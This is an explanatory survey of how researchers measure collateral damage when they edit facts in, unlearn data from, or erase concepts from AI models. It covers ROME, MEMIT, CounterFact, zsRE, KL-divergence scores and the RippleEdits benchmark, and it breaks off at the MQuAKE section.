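# Targeted removal and collateral damage in model editing, unlearning and concept erasure

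## What does it mean to change one thing in a model and leave the rest alone?

Knowledge editing, machine unlearning and concept erasure aim to change one thing in a trained AI model. A developer may want to correct an outdated fact in a language model, remove a person's private data or a body of dangerous knowledge, or stop an image generator from copying a living artist's style. Retraining the model on corrected data would in principle work, but it costs far too much for a large model, so researchers alter the existing one. They judge the result by its *efficacy* and *specificity*. Efficacy is how fully the change takes effect on its target. Specificity, sometimes called locality, is how little the model's behaviour changes on everything the intervention should leave alone. Knowledge or ability lost outside the target is called *collateral damage*.

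### Weights, layers and internal vectors

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 XL, used in much of the early research on editing, has about 1.5 billion of them. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a long list of numbers, called its internal vector or hidden state. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*). After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the last token's vector. Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", it predicts "Seattle".

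A model computes new vectors for each text using the same weights, so a change to the weights can affect how it processes any text. Meng and colleagues found evidence that the MLPs in the middle layers contribute heavily to recalling a fact when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. Their editing method, ROME, changes a single weight matrix in one of those layers. That matrix is a very small part of the model, but the model also uses it to process every other subject.

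Diffusion image generators also have weights, layers and internal vectors. They turn noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text prompt.

### Three kinds of intervention

Knowledge editing replaces a fact with another one. Its users judge it by what the model answers afterwards.

Unlearning removes something from a model without specifying what should replace it. The developer supplies a *forget set* of examples whose influence or knowledge should be removed, and usually a *retain set* of examples whose knowledge should be kept. The aim may be to remove only the influence of the forget examples, or to remove the whole area of knowledge they represent.

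Concept erasure removes a concept, such as gender or "horse", from a model's internal vectors or from the pictures a generator produces. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the two versions have different tests of success. Erasure from vectors may come with a guarantee, but only against a chosen class of predictors, such as linear classifiers, which try to predict the concept from a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Researchers test erasure in image generators by looking at the images they produce.

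### The Eiffel Tower moves to Rome

A common example in the editing literature is the false statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Researchers prefer false facts because the model cannot already know them. The questions someone might ask the model after this edit fall into five groups.

| Group | Example | Before | After a clean edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of … | Paris | Rome |
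| Paraphrase | The landmark known as the Eiffel Tower can be found in … | Paris | Rome |
| Entailed fact | In which country does the Eiffel Tower stand? | France | Italy |
| Neighbouring knowledge | In which city is the Louvre? | Paris | Paris |
| Distant knowledge | What is the chemical symbol for gold? | Au | Au |

An edit should change the target fact, its paraphrases and the facts it entails, while leaving neighbouring and distant knowledge unchanged. If only the target sentence changes, the model has just learned a string of words. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, has changed too much if the model then places the Louvre there as well.

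Even the upper rows of the table are harder to satisfy than they look. ROME edits a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the reverse statement, which starts with Seattle and ends with the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same criticism of the Eiffel Tower edit. For some prompts, the edited model writes fluently about a tower in Rome, which can give the false impression that the edit changed everything the model stores about the tower.

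Which facts belong in the entailed group is also uncertain. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether, when the target is "Paris is the capital of France", the model must also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Someone has to decide how far such a request reaches, because logic alone does not settle it.

The groups are kept separate because a model can do perfectly on one and very badly on another. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new fact), the edit succeeded in 100% of cases. But on questions about nearby subjects, the model preferred the true answer to the newly inserted one only 10.3% of the time, down from 83.0% before the edit. In one of their examples, after an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, two of the methods they tested also led the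 model to describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist.

The same sorting applies to unlearning and concept erasure, except that the target should disappear rather than change. If an image generator should no longer produce horses, a prompt for "a jockey at the racetrack" corresponds to the paraphrase, because it calls for a horse without naming one. Donkeys count as neighbouring knowledge.

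### What makes something a neighbour

The Louvre question is close to the edited fact in both topic and wording, since it also asks in which city a landmark stands. If the model gets it wrong, we can't tell from that question alone whether the similar topic or the similar wording caused the error. Other questions can help separate the two. "When was the Eiffel Tower completed?" has the same subject but a different form. "In which city is the Brandenburg Gate?" has the same form but doesn't involve Paris. "Where was Gustave Eiffel born?" shares the word "Eiffel" with the edited fact.

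Bushipaka et al. (2025), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, sort the neighbour sets in the unlearning literature along similar lines. If the target is Benedetto Varchi, an Italian historian, direct neighbours are entities immediately connected to him, and indirect neighbours are people from the same context, such as Leonardo Bruni. Syntactic neighbours are questions with the same wording but a different name, such as "When was Donald Trump born?" for "When was Benedetto Varchi born?" In a case study of entity unlearning, Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found that performance fell most on questions with the same sentence structure, even though these can seem distant from the target when sorted by subject.

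*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed comparison with a test called SUITE. One topic the model should forget is the 1986 break-up of the space shuttle Challenger. The questions it should still be able to answer include 16 tiers that get progressively further from that topic, starting with other facts about the same shuttle. A separate set copies the form of the questions to be forgotten ("How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?"), and another reuses their words, for example by asking about the depth of Challenger Deep, a place on the ocean floor.

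The damage varied between kinds of neighbour, and the pattern depended on the method. Peleg and colleagues first unlearned the topic from a small Llama model, using a simpler training set that contained no neighbours by form or by word. JensUn, a method that pushes the model towards refusing, left accuracy on topic tiers 1 to 5 at 36% but lowered accuracy on same-form questions from 36% to 24%. RMU, which pushes the internal vectors for forget questions in a random direction, barely changed accuracy on same-form questions (34%) but lowered it on shared-word questions from 70% to 56%. It affected every "Challenger" with a capital letter, but not the lower-case word. On the closest tier, which covers other facts about the shuttle, both methods lowered accuracy from 44% to zero. So topic does matter, at least for the most closely related facts, but a tester who checked only tiers 1 to 5 would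 have passed both methods.

Two questions can also be close inside the model, which a reader can't tell from their wording. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the degree to which two vectors point the same way. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had to forget the full names of invented authors. The internal vectors for questions about those names were more similar to the vectors for name questions about different authors than to those for other questions about the same authors, such as their birthplace. The models had already gone through unlearning when they were measured, and the questions follow rigid templates, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary text.

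In image generators too, concepts that are close in topic are not always close in the model's internal vectors. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much concepts overlap with their neighbours in Stable Diffusion, measuring overlap as the share of a concept's vectors that lie within a typical within-concept distance of some neighbour's vector. For "horse", with seven neighbours such as donkey and mare, the overlap was 0.81. For "castle", with nearly as many neighbours, including fortress and palace, it was only 0.27. Although a person would consider a palace about as close to a castle as a donkey is to a horse, it is much further away in the model's vectors.

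The vectors seem to be the better predictor of damage. *GONE* (2026), a study of unlearning facts linked in a knowledge graph (a network of entities and the relations between them), found that damage to a retained fact tracked how similar its internal vectors were to those of the forgotten facts. Facts that are close in the graph do not necessarily have similar vectors. However, vectors are specific to one model, so researchers have to draw up the list of neighbours again for each model.

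### Compared with what?

"Leave the rest alone" also needs a standard, and two are in use.

The first standard compares the altered model with the original. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, define locality as the share of retained examples on which the altered model gives the same output as before. The output need not be correct, so if the original gave the wrong date for a battle and the altered model gives the right one, the change counts against locality.

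The other standard is the *retrained reference*, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Write D for the training data, S for the forget set and A for the training procedure. The original model is A(D), and the reference is A(D∖S), the result of training on everything except S. Because training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the examples, the comparison is between two probability distributions over models. A widely used definition requires that for every set R of possible models

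Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell by any test whether a model had gone through unlearning or had never seen the data. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) applies the same standard in a looser, practical form: it rates methods by how well their accuracy agrees with that of a retrained model, and does not reward low accuracy on the forget set for its own sake.

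The same change can be a failure by one of the two standards and a success by the other. Yoon, Jun and No describe a model that became better at mathematics by training on another company's worked solutions without permission. The developer must now delete them, and afterwards the model is worse at mathematics in general. This is collateral damage when the model is compared with the original. But if a model retrained without those solutions would also lack the skill, the deletion should remove it, and a method that preserved it would have left some of the solutions' influence in place.

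Disagreement can also arise on the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset of shapes, in which the forget set contains two circles and a star. A model retrained without these three examples still classifies the circles correctly because many other circles remain in the training data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. Since retraining this way counts as perfect deletion, a method that made the model fail on all three would have gone too far.

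In knowledge editing, the edited model is usually compared with the original. Triantafillou and colleagues mention an alternative standard, a model trained from the start with the desired fact. Nobody has training data in which the Eiffel Tower always stood in Rome, but the idea is useful because the guidebooks to Paris in such data would differ too. Some changes to neighbouring facts that count as damage when compared with the original model would then be correct.

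### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers use "unlearning" for different problems and then apply the wrong tests, but the papers take opposite views on which problems the word should cover.

Triantafillou and colleagues propose the term *untraining* for removing the influence of the specific examples in S, as when a user withdraws personal data. The reference is A(D∖S). They reserve *unlearning* for removing everything that the examples represent, such as the ability to help with weapons, where no one can list every relevant document. Let S_full be all the training examples of the behaviour, of which S is a sample. The reference is then A(D∖S_full), and the method has to generalise from S to S_full. The two problems coincide if S already contains every instance. If S holds only typical examples that the model never memorised, untraining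 requires almost no change to the model, while unlearning may require a large one.

Yoon, Jun and No would reserve "machine unlearning" for deletion of a precisely specified dataset, which is what the other paper calls untraining. For the remaining aims they suggest separate names:

- *suppression* lowers the probability of certain outputs;
- *obfuscation* distorts the internal vectors so that answers on the target become useless;
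- *editing* overwrites one answer with another;
- *refusal* trains the model to decline.

Filters that act while the model is running are another group because they leave the weights unchanged. On this view, WMDP, a well-known test of whether accuracy falls on questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, measures suppression of a capability. Triantafillou and colleagues treat removing dangerous knowledge as a leading example of unlearning proper.

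The choice of reference matters more than the choice of words. A model that refuses every question about the target gets a perfect score on a test of non-disclosure, but may still be far from a model retrained without the target data, which would often give a partly right answer. The main objection to using a retrained model as the reference is that retraining a frontier model to check one deletion costs too much. Yoon, Jun and No accept substitutes if the developer states them, such as a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint saved before the data was added. A retrained model or a stated substitute suits privacy and copyright requests well. It suits dangerous knowledge less well, because an operator wants the answer gone even if permitted documents would have taught it, and wants the rest of the model to work as before.

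### Why one score cannot rank two methods

Almost every method has a setting that controls how strongly it acts, so one method can produce a range of results. Peleg and colleagues, for example, varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and found that higher rates improved forgetting but damaged what the model should have kept. A method's *trade-off curve* shows removal of the target on the horizontal axis and retention of other knowledge on the vertical axis, and joins the best results at each level of removal. Retention normally falls as removal increases.

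Suppose two methods remove target knowledge from a model. Method A retains 98% of the model's other knowledge when it has removed half of the target, 90% when it has removed 80%, and only 60% when it has removed 95%. Method B retains 92%, 88% and 80% at the same three points. B overtakes A somewhere between 80% and 95% removal, so a developer should choose A if 80% removal is enough and B if 95% is required.

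If each method is scored by the average of its removal and retention, the ranking depends on which settings are compared. A at its middle setting scores higher than B at its lightest, 85 to 71, but B scores higher when both are at their strongest, 87.5 to 77.5. Comparing each method at its best setting is fairer, and B then scores higher by 87.5 to 85, but it is still the wrong choice for the developer who needs only 80% removal.

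Erasure methods can differ widely in how well they remove a target concept and how well they preserve its neighbours. Wang and colleagues found that, averaged over five target concepts, the target reappeared for 3.5% of indirect prompts after erasure with STEREO, but the neighbour-preservation score was only 18.0. With SEOT, the neighbour score was 85.1, but the target reappeared for 24.5% of indirect prompts. Neither method did better on both measures. A comparison means more when it holds one measure fixed. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) does this by comparing damage to retained knowledge at the same level of forgetting.

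## How is damage to other facts measured after an edit?

Papers on knowledge editing usually report scores for efficacy, paraphrase success and specificity. Most researchers compute these scores on zsRE or CounterFact, two datasets that define specificity differently.

### zsRE and CounterFact

zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, is a question-answering dataset from 2017 that researchers later adopted for editing. In the version that Meng and colleagues used to test ROME, each of 10,000 records holds a fact to insert, a paraphrase of it and one unrelated fact. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is the model's most probable one. Paraphrase success is the same share for the reworded question. Specificity is the share of unrelated questions on which the edited model's most probable answer is the one in the dataset.

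This specificity score hardly changes after an edit. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% before any edit and between 23.2% and 24.9% after edits with seven editors. Meng and colleagues concluded that the score is "not a sensitive measure of model damage". The test questions come from a huge range of possible facts, whereas damage is most likely to affect facts about related subjects.

They built CounterFact to test those subjects. It holds 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert, two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbours. The neighbours all share the true answer that the edit replaces. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, they would be other things in Paris, such as the Louvre. Let P\* be the edited model's probability for an answer. The scores are then:

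- efficacy = share of edits with P\*(new answer | edit prompt) > P\*(old answer | edit prompt)
- paraphrase success = the same share for the paraphrased prompts
- specificity = share of neighbour prompts with P\*(old answer | neighbour prompt) > P\*(new answer | neighbour prompt)

The inequality is reversed in the last line because the old answer is still correct for the neighbours. Meng and colleagues also report the average difference between the two probabilities, which shows how strongly the model favours one answer over the other.

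CounterFact detects damage that zsRE does not. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PMET*, inserted 10,000 facts from each dataset into GPT-J with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers. Specificity fell from 83.5% to 73.7% on CounterFact, but only from 27.0% to 26.6% on zsRE. The unedited model scores well below 100% on both, so a specificity score means little without the score before the edit. Neither dataset's specificity score covers entailed facts, which the later benchmark RippleEdits tests.

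CounterFact and zsRE are still standard datasets. *AlphaEdit* (2024), which introduced a widely used editing method, repeats the CounterFact formulas, and *MuEdit* (2026) still reports accuracy against fixed answers on zsRE. The names of the metrics vary more than the formulas. For example, *MuEdit* uses "specificity" for what most other papers call efficacy.

### Three ways to score one answer

"The edited model gives the right answer" can mean several things when the answer is longer than one token. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A man called Mike also works at the Illinois Institute, and the answer to the test question, "Where does Mike work?", should stay the same.

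In this example, every word is one token, and the edited model assigns the following invented probabilities. Each is conditional on the earlier words of the same answer.

| Position | Old answer | Probability | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illinois | 0.20 | Massachusetts | 0.02 |
| 2 | Institute | 0.70 | Institute | 0.90 |
| 3 | of | 0.99 | of | 0.99 |
| 4 | Technology | 0.95 | Technology | 0.99 |
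| Product | | 0.13 | | 0.02 |

Suppose also that the model's most probable first word is "Chicago", at 0.50.

*Exact-answer accuracy* compares the answer the model writes with the one in the dataset. The model starts with "Chicago", so it scores 0. It would also score 0 for "IIT", although that is correct.

To measure *token accuracy*, the tester gives the model the question together with the correct answer. At each position, the tester checks whether the model rates the correct token as the most probable one, given the correct tokens before it. Researchers call this teacher forcing. If the model gets only "Illinois" wrong in a four-word answer, it scores 75%.

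*Old-versus-new comparison*, the CounterFact method, multiplies the probabilities along each answer and compares the products. Since 0.13 is larger than 0.02, the model passes.

The same model therefore scores 0%, 75% or 100% on the same question, depending on the measure. Under token accuracy, it gets credit for completing "Illinois" with "Institute of Technology", which requires no knowledge of Mike. It gets credit in the comparison for preferring one answer to another, even though it would give neither if it generated its own answer.

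Teacher forcing also inflates efficacy. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on three models with questions from ordinary question-answering datasets. Average efficacy was 95.6% by the usual procedure, but 38.9% when the models wrote their answers freely and another language model judged them. The usual procedure also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, which contributed to the gap. With GRACE, a method that stores edits in added components, efficacy on Llama-3-8B fell from 99.9% to 1.8%, mainly because the edited model gave the right answer and then continued with false information.

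Exact matching errs in the other direction because it marks answers as wrong when they use a synonym or different formatting, as *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out.

### What the model believed before the edit

All three scores compare the edited model's answer with one in the dataset, which the original model may never have given. In *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025) object that accuracy on the usual questions is below 30% before editing, so it can't show whether the model's wrong answers have changed. They instead count the answers that stay the same after the edit.

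To measure the mismatch, Liu and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 specificity questions from each dataset before any edit, and had a second language model judge whether the answers agreed with the dataset's. They then computed the standard scores separately for questions where the answers agreed and questions where they did not.

| Questions | Share of questions | Exact-answer accuracy | Token accuracy | Old-versus-new |
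|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, model agrees | 33% | 0.5% | 40.6% | not applicable |
| zsRE, model disagrees | 67% | 0.0% | 37.6% | not applicable |
| CounterFact, model agrees | 51% | 35.7% | not reported | 97.6% |
| CounterFact, model disagrees | 49% | 0.0% | not reported | 81.2% |

Only about a third of the zsRE questions concerned a belief that the model held in the dataset's expected form. Even on those, exact-answer accuracy was 0.5%. A chat model often fails exact matching because it replies with a sentence or words a name differently. When accuracy starts this low, it can fall almost no further, however much harm an edit does.

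The token accuracies are more worrying because they look reasonable. The model scored 40.6% where it agreed with the dataset and 37.6% where it did not, a difference of only three points, so most of the score can't come from knowing the facts. Liu and colleagues attribute it to words that are easy to predict once the first part of the answer is given, like "Institute" in Mike's case. The CounterFact comparison has a milder form of the same problem, since the model passed 81.2% of the questions on which its own answer disagreed with the dataset's.

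### KL divergence and top-k overlap

Liu and colleagues propose to drop the dataset's answers and compare the edited model with the original. At the end of a question, each model has a probability for every token that could come next. Their first score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between these two sets of probabilities:

KL = Σ P(w) · log( P(w) / P\*(w) ),

where P is the original model, P\* is the edited one, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two models agree completely and has no upper limit. Because P(w) multiplies each term, the score rises most when the edited model loses confidence in something the original considered likely.

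The second score, *top-k overlap*, is easier to interpret. It is the share of the k most probable tokens that the two models have in common. At k = 1, it measures how often both models have the same most probable token. Larger values of k also include the next most probable tokens.

The following invented probabilities show what these scores add. An edit has changed the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, and the test question is "In which city is the Louvre?" For simplicity, only five next tokens are possible.

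| Next token | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Lyon | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| London | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Vienna | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Rome | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The CounterFact comparison uses only the probabilities of Paris and Rome. Paris is still more likely, at 0.10 against 0.05, so the comparison shows no damage, even though the model now places the Louvre in London. KL divergence uses every row. Paris alone contributes 0.80 × log(0.80/0.10), or about 1.66 with natural logarithms, and the other four rows lower the total to 1.60. The top-1 overlap is zero. The top-3 overlap is two thirds because Paris and London are in both top-3 lists.

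Real edits often produce changes of this kind. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Without any terms to protect other knowledge, their method changed the model's top choice on 98.0% of the neighbour prompts. Switches to a token from the corresponding edit's new answer made up 19.0 percentage points of that, and switches to something else made up the other 79.0. After 3,000 zsRE edits, 49.1% of the top choices on unrelated questions had changed, with switches to the new answer making up 0.1 points. Some of the remaining changes may be towards the new answers of other edits in the batch, which the analysis does not separate out. Either way, a test that checks for only one particular wrong answer would miss most of the damage.

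Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) had already used KL divergence as a damage score in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*. They applied it to CounterFact's neighbour prompts after noticing that an edit placing the Louvre in Rome also made related words such as "Vatican" more likely. They also put the inserted statement in front of each prompt. For GPT-J edited with ROME, this lowered ordinary CounterFact specificity from 79% to 33% and raised the KL divergence about fivefold. The unedited model's specificity also fell, from 83% to 63%, so the added sentence accounts for part of the drop. Still, with the harder prompts, the ordinary specificity score also showed a good deal of damage that had been hidden before. Even with a better formula, measuring damage still requires well-chosen prompts and adaptive search methods that look for failures in a particular model.

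### Weakening the protection on purpose

To find out which scores respond to damage, Liu and colleagues varied how well an edit protected other knowledge. MEMIT minimises a sum of two terms, one that inserts the new facts and one that penalises changes to what the edited layer computes for other subjects. A weight called λ sets the strength of the protective term. They inserted 2,000 facts in a single batch at five values of λ, from a hundred times the usual setting of 15,000 down to a hundredth of it. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on zsRE:

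| λ | Exact-answer accuracy | Token accuracy | Same top choice as original | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.0% | 38.6% | 100% | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.3% | 41.1% | 49.5% | 0.92 |
| 150,000 | 5.8% | 46.5% | 17.0% | 3.94 |
| 15,000 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 13.2% | 4.78 |
| 1,500 | 4.0% | 39.1% | 5.6% | 5.02 |
| 150 | 0.8% | 23.9% | 4.5% | 4.76 |

As protection was weakened from the strongest setting to the usual one, agreement with the original model's top choice fell from 49.5% to 13.2%, while exact-answer accuracy rose from 0.3% to 6.4% and token accuracy rose from 41.1% to 45.8%. Anyone relying on accuracy alone would have concluded that weaker protection preserved more knowledge. At λ = 1,500, token accuracy was slightly higher than before the edit, even though the model's top choice had changed on more than 94% of the questions. Token accuracy fell clearly below its pre-edit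 level only at the weakest setting.

The inserted answers are short names, like those in the test, which may explain the rise. Two thousand of them may have taught Qwen to reply with only a name instead of a sentence, which would help it match the dataset without any gain in knowledge.

The other combinations of model and dataset were less extreme. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact, the old-versus-new score fell from 89.7% to 87.1% across the whole range of λ, while agreement on the top choice fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. The change in the old-versus-new score was in the right direction, but so small that a reader could mistake it for noise.

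The choice of score also affects which editing method looks best. Liu and colleagues ranked ten methods by specificity on Llama, once on each of two datasets, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. τ averaged 0.10 for the accuracy-based scores and 0.82 for KL divergence and top-k overlap. On zsRE, AlphaEdit had higher token accuracy than MEMIT (45.3% vs. 43.3%) but kept the original top choice on fewer questions (32.6% vs. 46.0%).

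These experiments are strong evidence that the old scores are insensitive, but weaker evidence that the new ones measure harm. Some agreement between the protective term and KL divergence is expected, because the first penalises departure from the original model inside the network and the second measures it in the output. The agreement is also imperfect, since KL divergence fell slightly at the weakest setting in the table above.

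### A changed answer is not always a worse one

KL divergence and top-k overlap count harmless and harmful changes alike. If "London" in the Louvre example is replaced with "The", the first word of "The Louvre is in Paris", the model has gone from answering with one word to answering in a sentence, and the answer is still right. The KL divergence is still 1.60, because the formula uses the words' probabilities and not their meanings. Both measures also count corrections, as any comparison with the original model does. If the labels "Paris" and "London" are swapped in the original table, the change becomes a correction, but the KL divergence is still 1.60.

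If the edits did teach Qwen to answer with bare names, some of its fall from 49.5% to 13.2% reflects a change of style rather than lost knowledge. The scores alone can't show how much, so someone would have to compare the full answers before and after the edit and sort the changes into losses, corrections and rewordings. They would also have to separate out facts that the edit entails, because a score that counts every change as damage would penalise the edit for updating them.

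The scores can also miss harm, because Liu and colleagues compute them only for the first token of the answer. If both models begin with "The" but name different cities at the end of the sentence, the scores don't detect the difference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the last position of the question does not capture everything about the text that follows. Jeong and colleagues check agreement at every position of a reference answer, which covers more of the answer but uses teacher forcing again.

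Later papers have begun to use the new scores alongside the old. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports KL divergence and top-k overlap in addition to standard specificity. Using both makes sense because KL divergence and top-k overlap detect that something changed, while specificity gives a rough indication of whether the model still produces the correct answer.

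### Perplexity and general benchmarks

Specificity tests use short questions about single facts. An edit can also harm a model's general command of language, and *perplexity* is a common way to check for this. It measures how well a model predicts a piece of existing text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens) ).

To measure damage, a tester computes the model's perplexity on text unrelated to the target, before and after the edit. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every token in the text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. The test needs no questions or reference answers, and a sharp rise in perplexity is a clear sign that the edit has broken something basic.

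Perplexity is a poor way to detect the loss of a single fact because it averages over every token. Suppose a 1,000-token passage mentions where the Louvre is, and an edit cuts the probability of "Paris" at that point from 0.8 to 0.008. If nothing else changes, a perplexity of 10 rises only to about 10.05, even though the model has practically lost the fact.

The meaning of a low perplexity also depends on the text used to compute it. For some edits, *LOKI* (2026) computes perplexity on the text that the edit should teach, where a low value is a sign that the edit worked but doesn't measure damage to other facts.

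CounterFact includes a simpler check on fluency, a score for the variety of word pairs and triples in the model's writing, which drops when the model repeats itself. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J lowered the score from 621.8 to 387.8. The score detects only gross failures. On GPT-2 XL, ROME (621.9) and a restrained form of fine-tuning (621.4) scored almost the same, but 15 volunteers who read samples from both found the ROME text somewhat less fluent.

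General benchmarks test abilities rather than individual facts, and they clearly detect a collapse in those abilities. Jeong and colleagues averaged results on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, exam questions, open questions, sentiment and translation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average fell from 62.1 to 17.5 after 3,000 CounterFact edits with ROME, a method designed to edit one fact at a time.

Benchmark averages can also miss extensive damage. After the same edits with UltraEdit, a method designed for long series of edits, the average was still 60.8, but the model kept only 6.4% of its original top choices on the neighbour prompts. After 3,000 zsRE edits with a fine-tuning method called LocFT-BF, the average was still 62.1, but nearly half of the top choices on unrelated questions had changed. Benchmarks test few of the facts a model has stored, and many of their tasks depend more on skill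 than on recall. Some of the changes will also have been harmless, but a steady benchmark score can't establish that.

The format of a benchmark can hide damage too. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared a model before and after a set of ROME edits. Scores barely changed on a benchmark based on the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No". But when the edited model generated free text, it often ignored the prompt and wrote about the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union. One of the inserted facts was about Tirana, the capital of Albania.

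## Which other facts ought to change with an edit, and do they?

A model that changed only its answer to the edited question would have perfect specificity, but its answers would contradict one another. For example, it would give Rome as the Eiffel Tower's city and France as its country.

The number of facts that should change along with the target varies widely between edits. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call this number the *severity* of an edit. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum, the language spoken in Rome and many other facts. Giving the musician Prince another sibling would change far fewer.

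### The six RippleEdits criteria

Cohen and colleagues built the benchmark RippleEdits, which represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Prince, sibling, Tyka Nelson). Their main example adds a false sibling for Prince, Nicholas Carminowe. Four of the benchmark's six criteria check whether the model updates other facts that should change with the edit, and two check whether it keeps the facts that should stay the same.

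| Criterion | Example question | Right answer after the edit | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince, because the relation holds in both directions | Change |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession | Change |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, because Prince founded the label | Change |
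| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe | Change |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson | Stillness |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before | Stillness |

Both compositional tests combine the edited fact with another one. In compositionality I, the model must first use the edited fact to get from Prince to Carminowe, and then recall what Carminowe did. In compositionality II, the edited fact comes last, and the question never mentions Prince by name.

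Cohen and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote question templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations. The benchmark has 2,000 edits based on recent additions to Wikidata, 1,000 on randomly chosen facts and 1,000 on subjects whose Wikipedia pages were among the most viewed. The recent edits insert real facts, while the others insert false ones made by swapping in an object of the same type, such as London for Paris as the capital of France. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions on average, all within two steps of the edited fact.

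The test leaves out edits that failed on the target fact. It also leaves out questions for which the model lacked the necessary knowledge before the edit, so a low score can't be explained by the model never having known Carminowe's profession.

### The results from 2023

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, a method that trains a second network to produce the weight changes. Average accuracy over the six criteria was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model, the method and the subset. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on four of the criteria, averaged over the three subsets:

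| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |

The last column, relation specificity, measures collateral damage to other facts about the same subject, which should have stayed as they were. The test keeps only questions that the unedited model answered correctly, so that model would have scored 100%. After an edit, the model got more than 60% of them wrong, so the edits damaged these facts as well as failing to change some that should have changed.

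Subject aliasing was the exception, scoring at least 86.8% in every setting. Logical generalization depended heavily on the subject's popularity. With ROME on GPT-J, the score was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because editing a popular subject has more consequences.

When an edited model failed a question, it usually did not repeat the old answer. In a sample of 200 failures of ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the model gave the original answer in 20.5% of cases. It gave a reply such as "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest.

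The best scores came from *in-context editing*, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". For popular subjects on LLaMA, it scored 57.2% on logical generalization, compared with 22.0% for ROME, and 78.0% on relation specificity, compared with 20.6%. GPT-3, a much larger model, averaged 77.7% on the same subset but only 31.0% on logical generalization, partly because it often declined to answer. These results show that the models could work out many of the consequences of a new fact when it was in the prompt. In-context editing is less useful as a permanent correction, since the change lasts only while the fact is in the prompt.

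### Longer chains in MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested chains of two to four facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because the model must use one fact to reach the next.

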